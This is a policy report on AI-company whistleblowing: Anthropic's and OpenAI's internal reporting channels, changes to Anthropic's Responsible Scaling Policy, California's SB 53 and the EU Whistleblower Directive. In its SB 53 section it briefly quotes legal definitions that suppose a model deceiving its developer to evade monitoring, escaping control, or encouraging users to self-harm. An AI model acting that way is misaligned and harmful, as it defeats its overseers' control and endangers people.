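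The institute's record of such disputes comes mostly from the press and rarely shows who was right. In one case, OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason, and the index contains no evidence that her dismissal was connected to her opposition. An AI engineer at DeepMind claims that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. In another British case, an employment tribunal rejected a Google sales employee's claim that the company had punished her for whistleblowing.

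Published results would help more than a list of disputes. Suppose OpenAI reported that staff had escalated 40 safety concerns in a year, that Compliance had closed 34 after finding the decisions had been properly made, that the other six had gone to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, and that one had delayed a launch. Readers couldn't tell whether the 34 deserved more attention, but they could see whether escalating a concern ever changes a decision. Staff could also compare the figures with what they knew of their colleagues' complaints. AIWI would also like companies to publish how satisfied people who raised concerns were with the process, and how many of them later left.

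### Evidence on whether internal channels work

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and reports that a large share did not know of or did not understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would be useless, or even a trap. One person in its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures, and another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than outright dismissal. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which staff had taken whistleblowing training.

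AIWI does not state on its campaign page how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to a whistleblower charity, so the results may exaggerate the problem. The results still show that some staff are afraid even to ask how the reporting system works, and a well-written policy will not fix that if employees never open it. The institute suggests a benchmark that any company could test, which is that at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

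The best-known large study of hotlines comes from outside the AI industry. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies, and the reports dated from 2004 to 2017, as Welch explained in Security Magazine. They compared how heavily staff used each company's system with the company's later troubles, using a separate database of government fines.

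Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and that the amounts were smaller. According to a summary of the research on JD Supra, these companies paid 20.4% less in total settlements when someone sued them. They also had fewer whistleblower complaints to the government agency that handles retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud.

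In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) interpret a large number of reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early. They compare such a company to a family in which a teenager brings troubles to the dinner table.

The study shows an association, but the hotlines may not have caused it. Well-managed companies might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. NAVEX sells hotlines and benefits from the finding, although the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. All the companies in the sample were publicly listed and used the same hotline supplier.

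The implications for AI safety are less clear. The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where an investigator can usually establish whether somebody broke a rule. They resemble the falsified test much more than the early launch. The study also measures benefits to the company and does not measure whether the people who reported received an honest answer. Fewer lawsuits could mean that managers fixed the problems, or that they settled complaints quietly before anyone outside heard of them.

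## Anthropic: reporting breaches of a policy that leadership can rewrite

Published rules let Anthropic staff report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. The rules help an employee who can show that the company broke the policy, but they do much less for one who objects to the company dropping a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the RSP's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

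### How a report travels

Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish such rules without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. But California had passed a law with protections for AI whistleblowers that September, as Transformer noted.

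The policy covers suspected breaches of the RSP. Employees must report other suspected misconduct under separate Anthropic policies, which outsiders cannot read. AIWI called the published policy partial for this reason and found its relationship to the others confusing. For example, a false public claim about a safety test might break the RSP, consumer law or both, and an employee reporting it would have to work out which policy protected her.

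Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members. AIWI thought it also covered research partners and outside organisations that evaluate models, but wanted to know which ones. Anthropic states that the law protects people who report RSP breaches internally from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell which law the company meant.

In the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the RSP. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven co-founders, then held the post. Reports about his own conduct went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, another co-founder and the chief executive's sister. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, the hotline company whose data Stubben and Welch analysed.

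Anthropic gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. It added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. Employees can therefore ask whether something breaks the RSP before they accuse anyone, which helps because many people who notice a problem are unsure what the rule requires. Anthropic's summary of the update gives no deadline for answering these inquiries.

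Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets minimum standards for the reporting process. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so Anthropic could meet this requirement by sending the complaint to her, the same co-founder as before.

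Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, take proportionate action if it confirms the report, document its findings, and protect the reporter from retaliation. But the RSP sets no deadline for replying to the reporter and does not commit Anthropic to sharing the findings with them.

The board has a stronger claim to information than the person who made the report. It receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not confirm, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Including unconfirmed reports lets a director ask why, for example, the company has dismissed four complaints about the same team. Anthropic may also tell the public about a confirmed breach, but doesn't have to.

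AIWI praised Anthropic for promising to use internal and external reviews to monitor how well its reporting policy works, something no other frontier developer had publicly promised. Anthropic had already shared some information on how much staff used the system with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AIWI asks every company to publish such figures regularly. This would be useful to investors too, since Anthropic's stock market filing lists a culture that promotes a "truth-seeking environment" among its advantages, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

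### When the company changes the rule instead

An investigator who receives a report compares what the company did with what the RSP required. If the two differ, Anthropic can change either its conduct or the requirement, and it has sometimes changed the requirement.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed several shortfalls, including that it had completed its latest round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months because the company had found that rushing produced worse tests. An employee who had reported the delay would have been right, and the company would have responded by giving itself more time. That was sensible for a three-day delay, but Anthropic could also change the policy in response to a much more serious breach.

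A change to the security rules in May 2025 was more serious. That month, Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections, which are meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons and from stealing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also amended the RSP so that the security standard no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders". The previous version had explicitly excluded only insiders working for a state from this requirement.

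Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that people disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it would prevent even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Anthropic said it made the amendment because the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from theft.

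Suppose an engineer had found in April of that year that she could copy the weights without anyone noticing. She could have argued that the company would breach the standard if it relied on its existing security. After 14 May she could not have argued this, even if the weights were just as easy to steal.

The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of noncompliance, makes judgement calls about what the policy means, approves decisions to train or release models, and proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive. An employee who reports a breach to him may be telling him that he approved the wrong decision or misread a rule he helped to write. The second executive on the list of recipients partly remedies this conflict, since that person can hear the complaint independently.

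### Version 3 and the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with a much narrower set of conditions. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

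Under the current text, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
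- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It will then delay until it can match their safety measures.

If neither applies, the company can still pause, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But an employee can't report the company for deciding not to pause.

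The change also makes a breach harder to prove. In January 2026 an engineer could have compared the results of a model test with the safeguards the RSP required. Under version 3 she would also need to know how close Google and OpenAI were to building a similar model, or how good their safety arguments were. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply, and its employees will usually know even less about its rivals than its executives do.

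#### Who decided

Amodei and the board approved version 3 unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which summarises a TIME report. Under the RSP, the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes, but the trust cannot veto them. Employees have no formal role, and Anthropic's log of RSP updates contains no mention of a staff vote or consultation on version 3.

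Some employees clearly influenced the change. Karnofsky writes that he pushed for it for about a year and led the development of the new policy. He had unusually good access to leadership because the RSP was his main job and he is Daniela Amodei's husband. His example shows that someone inside the company could persuade leadership to relax a rule, but we can infer little from it about how an ordinary researcher who wanted to keep the rule would have fared.

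#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic presents the old promise as a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky gives more specific reasons. Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years its models might well reach abilities for which the old policy would have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve that so quickly without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

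Karnofsky also thinks the old policy relied on a clear line between safe and dangerous models that does not exist. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused alone during such uncertainty would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

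Karnofsky also believes the old rules put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If a test result would oblige the company to stop work for years, everyone involved has a reason to read it generously, and a researcher who insists that it is alarming will be unpopular. Under version 3, the company can acknowledge that a model is dangerous and continue working. This might make it easier for staff to be honest about the risk, but it also makes their honesty less likely to stop the work.

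#### What staff had told other people

Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and Karnofsky points out that the policy had included wording about what might happen if competitors made no similar commitments. But he concedes that people could easily believe the company had bound itself to pause, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum, one critic wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding. He said they had contrasted it with vaguer statements about not advancing the state of AI, and had told him he should hold the company to it. Another commenter said people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

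Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in these claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. It is reasonable to want those specifics, and private conversations are weak evidence of company policy. Still, if the critic's account is accurate, the employees either misunderstood the policy or knowingly overstated it. Leadership could have corrected a misunderstanding with a short message telling staff that the board might drop the promise if rivals kept going.

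Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), treated the change mainly as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments at once. Defenders answered that amending a policy by its own procedure is not the same as violating it. They are right about the procedure, so employees could not use the reporting channel to challenge the change. An employee who filed a noncompliance report on 25 February, saying that the company had broken its promise to pause, would have been told, correctly, that the promise no longer existed.

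The question came up again when Anthropic went public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A few weeks later, on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required.

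The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic might hold back a particular model without slowing its work in general. The filing also warned investors that the company's public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026). To learn what Amodei's promise meant in practice, an employee could reasonably ask what would make Anthropic delay a model while its rivals continued.

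### What staff can still hold the company to

Version 3 did create some new obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' dangers, its safeguards, and its reasons for continuing. It must also track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described. An engineer who knows that her team switched off a monitoring system in June can therefore check whether the next report mentions it.

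Before a Risk Report is final, Anthropic also asks employees for feedback on errors and gaps. It sends this feedback with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough. They must then promptly pass the feedback to the board and the trust. A researcher who thinks the report underrates a danger can therefore reach the directors without accusing anyone of a breach. That is much harder under OpenAI's policy. But the executives don't have to reply to her, and the directors and trustees normally see her comments only after the executives have approved the report.

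The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger competitors already create. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an independent analysis, highlights this extra oversight. This requirement is the part of version 3 most relevant to the old promise, which Anthropic dropped because of competition. If executives relied on the argument about competitors without both approvals, an employee could report a clear breach.

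Fewer employees may now see the evidence. Until July 2026 the RSP required Anthropic to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Mowshowitz put its headcount at about 5,300 by the end of September, so 200 would be fewer than one in 25.

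This matters because Anthropic relies on those readers as a safeguard, noting that they could object if the public version left out too much for outsiders to judge the risk. Two hundred people are enough to notice such an omission, but the RSP does not specify how the company should choose them. If Anthropic chose mainly senior staff who had worked on the report, they would be less likely to object than a wider group.

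About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the RSP. Like the reporting channel, the review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were good.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is best placed to object when Anthropic's leaders weaken a safety rule, because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) lists Neil "Buddy" Shah and Paul Christiano among the first five trustees. Shah, a global health executive, still chaired the trust in October 2026, and Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board. The first trustees served one-year terms. Trustees were to elect their own successors, and neither staff nor shareholders vote for them.

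The company's stock market filing, which it made public on 26 October 2026, divides power among five kinds of share:

| Share | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Class F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly run company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | A narrow set of matters |
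| Class A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit, but it could replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to do so. Libnanews' *Anthropic* (2026) says the trust advises the company and doesn't set its strategy. If the trustees had disliked version 3, they could have said so when the board consulted them. They could also have replaced directors, but that would have been a drastic way to settle a disagreement over one policy.

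OpenAI's crisis also shows what might happen if directors chosen by such a body confronted a popular chief executive. During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). But Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and a legal structure cannot make them stay.

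#### What the trustees know

The trustees would need good information to use any of these powers. In April 2026, two months after version 3, Anthropic amended the RSP to guarantee them regular briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. The amendment also let them demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required that they approve the reviewers.

Most of this information comes from the executives whose work the trustees are supposed to assess. Outside reviewers are the main exception, because they see almost all of a Risk Report and can publish their criticisms of it. If a trustee learns from the internal feedback that three researchers think a test was too easy, she can propose that the trust request a review from someone who doesn't work for Amodei.

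The RSP does not list the trustees among the people who receive noncompliance reports. An employee could write to one of them anyway, but she would have no promise of an answer, and before revealing confidential information she would need to be sure the company's rules allowed it. Commenting on a Risk Report is safer but only helps with concerns the report covers. Anthropic could easily add a trustee to the list, particularly for complaints about the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

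#### Who can overrule the trust

The filing also affects how permanent the trust's powers are. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which the company allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity.

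This gives some staff a formal vote at Anthropic, which is unusual, but they could not use it to make Amodei explain a decision. They could use it to help the founders override an independent body or, if the founders needed employees' support, to refuse to help them. An early employee who has pledged a fortune would have far more votes than a new safety researcher, regardless of what either knows about the models.

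The arrangement can end if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. That would start a 450-day transition, after which the founders' and employees' special shares would disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (2026). The trust would keep its right to appoint directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, although he sees its purpose as good governance in general more than AI safety.

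For now the founders hold most of the power that staff would need to influence. The seven of them have one vote each and decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, so Dario Amodei needs at least three of the others to agree with him. An employee who fails to persuade him could try another founder, but two of the others, Kaplan and Daniela Amodei, are the people who received RSP complaints under the December 2025 policy.

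### What departing employees may say

Employees who leave over a decision like adopting version 3 need to be free to explain why. In July 2024, weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said the company, unlike OpenAI, had never tied them to vested equity.

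McCandlish said the company was removing the terms from its standard agreements. He said people who had already signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose that they had signed. The unclear wording had made it hard for outsiders to know whether a former employee was silent by choice.

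The company has since put a version of this promise in the RSP. Anthropic says it will not impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must allow people to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

Anthropic can therefore still ask a departing employee not to criticise its business decisions. Whether the exception covered her would depend on how she worded her criticism. Saying that the new policy makes a catastrophe more likely plainly raises a safety concern, but saying that the executives misled employees about the old policy might not. The board can also remove the promise from the RSP, as it removed the promise to pause, though this alone would not change agreements already signed. A departing employee would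 be better protected if her own contract included the exception.

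## Laws that require a reply: California and the European Union

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their own reporting policies, but two laws give some employees a right to a reply that a company cannot remove. A California statute entitles certain staff of large AI developers to monthly updates on a safety report they have made. A European directive entitles almost anyone who works with a company to feedback, with reasons, within about three months. Both rights apply only after the person reports a danger or a breach, and neither law requires a chief executive to answer a question.

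### Who can use California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. One part requires developers to publish safety information. The other, in the state's Labor Code, protects employees who report problems.

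A company is a frontier developer under the Act if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must run an internal reporting channel. A start-up with revenue below the threshold could therefore train such a model and lawfully have no channel.

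The protections belong to "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures someone.
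- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A researcher who tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks clearly qualifies, and a security engineer who guards the weights probably does. A product engineer who happens to see a falsified test result probably does not. The law may not protect contractors either, because the definition mentions only employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

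A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
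- escape the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out much of what employees worry about. A chatbot that encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, one at a time, would not meet it, however many people were hurt over a year. The Act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so Google staff who object to the Pentagon's use of Gemini could not rely on the Act if that use was lawful.

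### What the company must send back

A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. A covered employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information shows a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules.

The company must then send her a monthly update on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. OpenAI's own policy doesn't guarantee that any director will hear of an engineer's objection to a launch, but the Act requires the company to share it with the directors if she is a covered employee and her concern meets the Act's definitions.

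The updates may not tell an employee much. A company could write "we are still looking into it" four months in a row, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require the company to give reasons for the outcome. The Act also names no penalty for a missed update. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, but only for breaches of the rules on publication, incidents and false statements. An employee could probably sue, since the courts can award attorney's fees for a successful action over any violation of the section, but few people would sue their employer over a missed update.

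The transparency rules make the channel more useful. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for handling such risks, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. The rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

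A covered employee who knows that her company has made a false public claim about catastrophic risk can therefore report a breach of state law, even if the company's policy has no category for such claims. If the Act had existed in 2024, members of OpenAI's Superalignment team might have argued that the 20% compute promise misled the public about how the company managed catastrophic risk.

A large developer can still drop a safety rule, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But if it makes a material change to the framework it publishes under the Act, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Staff can then read and criticize the justification, although the Act gives them no way to contest it.

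### After retaliation

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for a protected report, or from using a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside research groups such as METR. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation. This test is stricter than the one for the anonymous channel, which requires good faith.

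If she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. In the dispute Huo describes over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, a court applying SB 53 would hold the company to that standard only if the researchers first showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissals.

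She can also ask for a temporary order before the trial. The judge must consider how the alleged retaliation might discourage her colleagues from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Speed is important in AI because a researcher who got her job back after three years of litigation would return to models she had never worked on.

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying notices or by sending an annual written notice that every recipient acknowledges. Luskin (2025) criticized SB 53 as a whole in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited it with this requirement and with protecting internal reports.

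### The older law, and whom SB 53 leaves out

California protected whistleblowers long before SB 53. Its legislature enacted section 1102.5 of the Labor Code in 1984, according to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* The section, as reproduced by the law firm Shouse Law, bars employers from retaliating against employees who disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of law. Employees can tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section also protects employees whom the employer suspects of planning to report, and those who refuse to take part in something illegal.

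The burden of proof in SB 53 gave AI staff little that was new. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that the state's Supreme Court settled in 2022 which test applies to section 1102.5 claims, and Shouse Law describes the same two steps as in SB 53. The larger differences are elsewhere:

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
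| Reporting a breach of law | Yes, any law or regulation | Yes, for breaches of SB 53's transparency rules |
| Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | No | Yes |
| Trade secrets | Excluded from protection | No exclusion |
| Updates to the reporter | None | Monthly, from large developers |
| Civil penalty payable to the employee | Up to $10,000 per violation | None of its own |

SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in place for everyone else. If the product engineer finds that her company has published a false statement about catastrophic risk, section 1102.5 protects her when she reports it, because the statement breaches a state statute, but she has no right to monthly updates. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, neither section protects her.

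The difference over trade secrets could also matter, because explaining why a model is dangerous may require details of how it works. Section 1102.5 does not cover an employee who discloses trade secrets, but SB 53 limits who can see them. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sending a report to other agencies.

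### How the EU directive came to cover AI

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state had to write into national law, so the details differ between countries. It protects many more people than SB 53 does: employees, self-employed workers, contractors' staff, shareholders, directors, trainees and former staff, as well as job applicants who learned something during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report.

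The directive originally covered breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extended it to breaches of the Act itself. The law firm Kinstellar (2025) wrote in December that people who report such breaches would be protected against retaliation from 2 August 2026. Until then, the directive protected them only if their report also concerned an area it already covered.

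The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before that date. The new timetable in Article 113 postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so staff who see a problem with such a system may have no breach to report yet. The changes to the rules on high-risk systems, supervised testing and the powers of regulators do not affect whistleblowing. But Kinstellar wrote before the amendments, so anyone relying on the August 2026 date should check it in the amended Article 113.

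#### Feedback with reasons

A company with at least 50 workers must run a secure and confidential internal channel for reports. It must acknowledge a report within seven days, assign an impartial person or department to follow it up, and provide feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The directive defines feedback as information on the action the company has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for it.

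The EU directive requires something closer to an answer than California's monthly update, because a company that decides to do nothing has to give its reasons to the person who made the report. That person may have trouble checking the reasons, since the directive gives them no right to see the evidence. The directive lets member states decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, whereas SB 53 requires an anonymous channel.

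If the company punishes an employee, the EU directive requires her to show only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had duly justified grounds. In California, she would also need evidence that her report contributed to the punishment. Under the directive, she cannot sign away these rights, even in a contract that sends disputes to private arbitration. People who knowingly make false reports face penalties.

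#### Regulators and the press

An employee in the European Union can skip her company's internal channel and report directly to the authority her country has designated. The authority must acknowledge her report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

She can also write to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. The office opened a reporting tool at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of those companies can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says they can report anonymously in any EU language and follow progress through a secure inbox. The Commission names no deadline for a reply, and the directive's deadlines bind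 national authorities, but the directive does protect people who report to EU bodies.

The July amendments give the AI Office strong powers to follow up a tip about a system whose developer also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It can order the company to explain the system, inspect its premises in the EU, ask staff there for explanations, and fine the company for supplying misleading information. The AI Office can therefore demand the answer that an employee could not get, but the amendments don't require it to share that answer with her.

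The directive also protects some people who go public, which neither California section does. An employee may disclose a breach to the press if:

- she has reported it to an authority, whether or not she first used the internal channel, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline
- she reasonably believes it may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible
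- she reasonably believes that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively, or that reporting to one would risk retaliation

She may even disclose trade secrets if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach. The 2024 Right to Warn letter called for a similar freedom, but for risks in general. The directive does not override the rules on classified information, so it would be little help to someone worried about a secret military contract.

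### One report under both laws

A hypothetical company has labs in San Francisco and Dublin. On Thursday 1 October 2026, it releases a powerful general-purpose model and announces that it has completed every cyberattack test in its published framework. A tester at each lab knows that a third of the test runs crashed and believes that nobody repeated them.

Both report this internally on Monday 5 October. The tester in San Francisco alleges that the company made a false statement about following its framework. The tester in Dublin alleges that the company skipped testing the AI Act requires for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the directive's minimum terms, the two reports would go as follows:

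| Date | San Francisco | Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2026 | No reply due | Acknowledgement due |
| About 5 November | First monthly update due | Nothing due |
| About 5 December | Second update due | Nothing due |
| 31 December | Officers and directors receive the report, if the company shares reports at the end of each quarter | No duty to tell the board |
| About 5 January 2027 | Third update due | Nothing due |
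| 12 January | Nothing further due | Feedback due, with reasons |

If the third update says only that the investigation is continuing, the San Francisco tester can't insist on more. She can take the matter to the Attorney General, as she could have on the first day, but SB 53 sets no deadline for that office to reply.

Suppose the company writes to the tester in Dublin on 12 January that another team reran the tests on 29 September and that no further action is necessary. She cannot demand the logs, but she now has a claim that names a team and a date, and she may know someone on that team whom she could ask.

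If she still doubts the answer, she can go to the national authority on 13 January and expect feedback by about mid-April, or mid-July in a complicated case. If nobody has taken appropriate action by then, she may go to the press. If she had gone to the authority on 5 October instead, she could have reached that point in early January, or early April in a complicated case. The company may well have replaced the model before the slower of these routes ends. She could go public at once if she thought the danger was imminent, but a court might later find her belief unreasonable.

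### A question about strategy

Suppose an Anthropic employee asks what would make the company delay a model while its rivals continued. She wants to know whether Dario Amodei's promise to take as long as safety required means anything in practice. She has no evidence of danger and does not think anyone has broken a rule.

SB 53 does not require the company to answer her. To use the anonymous channel, she would need information indicating a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and her question indicates neither. The directive defines breaches more broadly, to include reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules without technically breaking them. But she suspects nothing of this kind, so she would have no right to feedback. Even a recognised union would probably struggle to get an answer to this question under British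 law.

Her position would change if she found a memo in which executives had agreed never to delay a model while a competitor was ahead. If she were a covered employee in California, she could report that the public promise was a misleading statement about how the company managed catastrophic risk. The company would have to update her every month on its investigation of the allegation, though it still would not have to explain its strategy. Both laws therefore help an employee who already has evidence that leadership is misleading people far more than one who is trying to find out whether it is.

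### Dangers that break no law

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that employees of AI companies see risky practices before any law forbids them, and that Congress should expand the protections it is considering. Koch, of AIWI, is hardly neutral, but the argument about timing is strong. Legislators usually ban a practice after somebody shows them it is dangerous, and in AI that person may well be an employee.

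Engineers are also better at judging danger than legality. A researcher may understand why a model could help an attacker shut down a power grid but not know whether releasing it breaks the law. If the law protects her only when she reports a violation, she needs a lawyer before she can safely tell the Attorney General what she knows.

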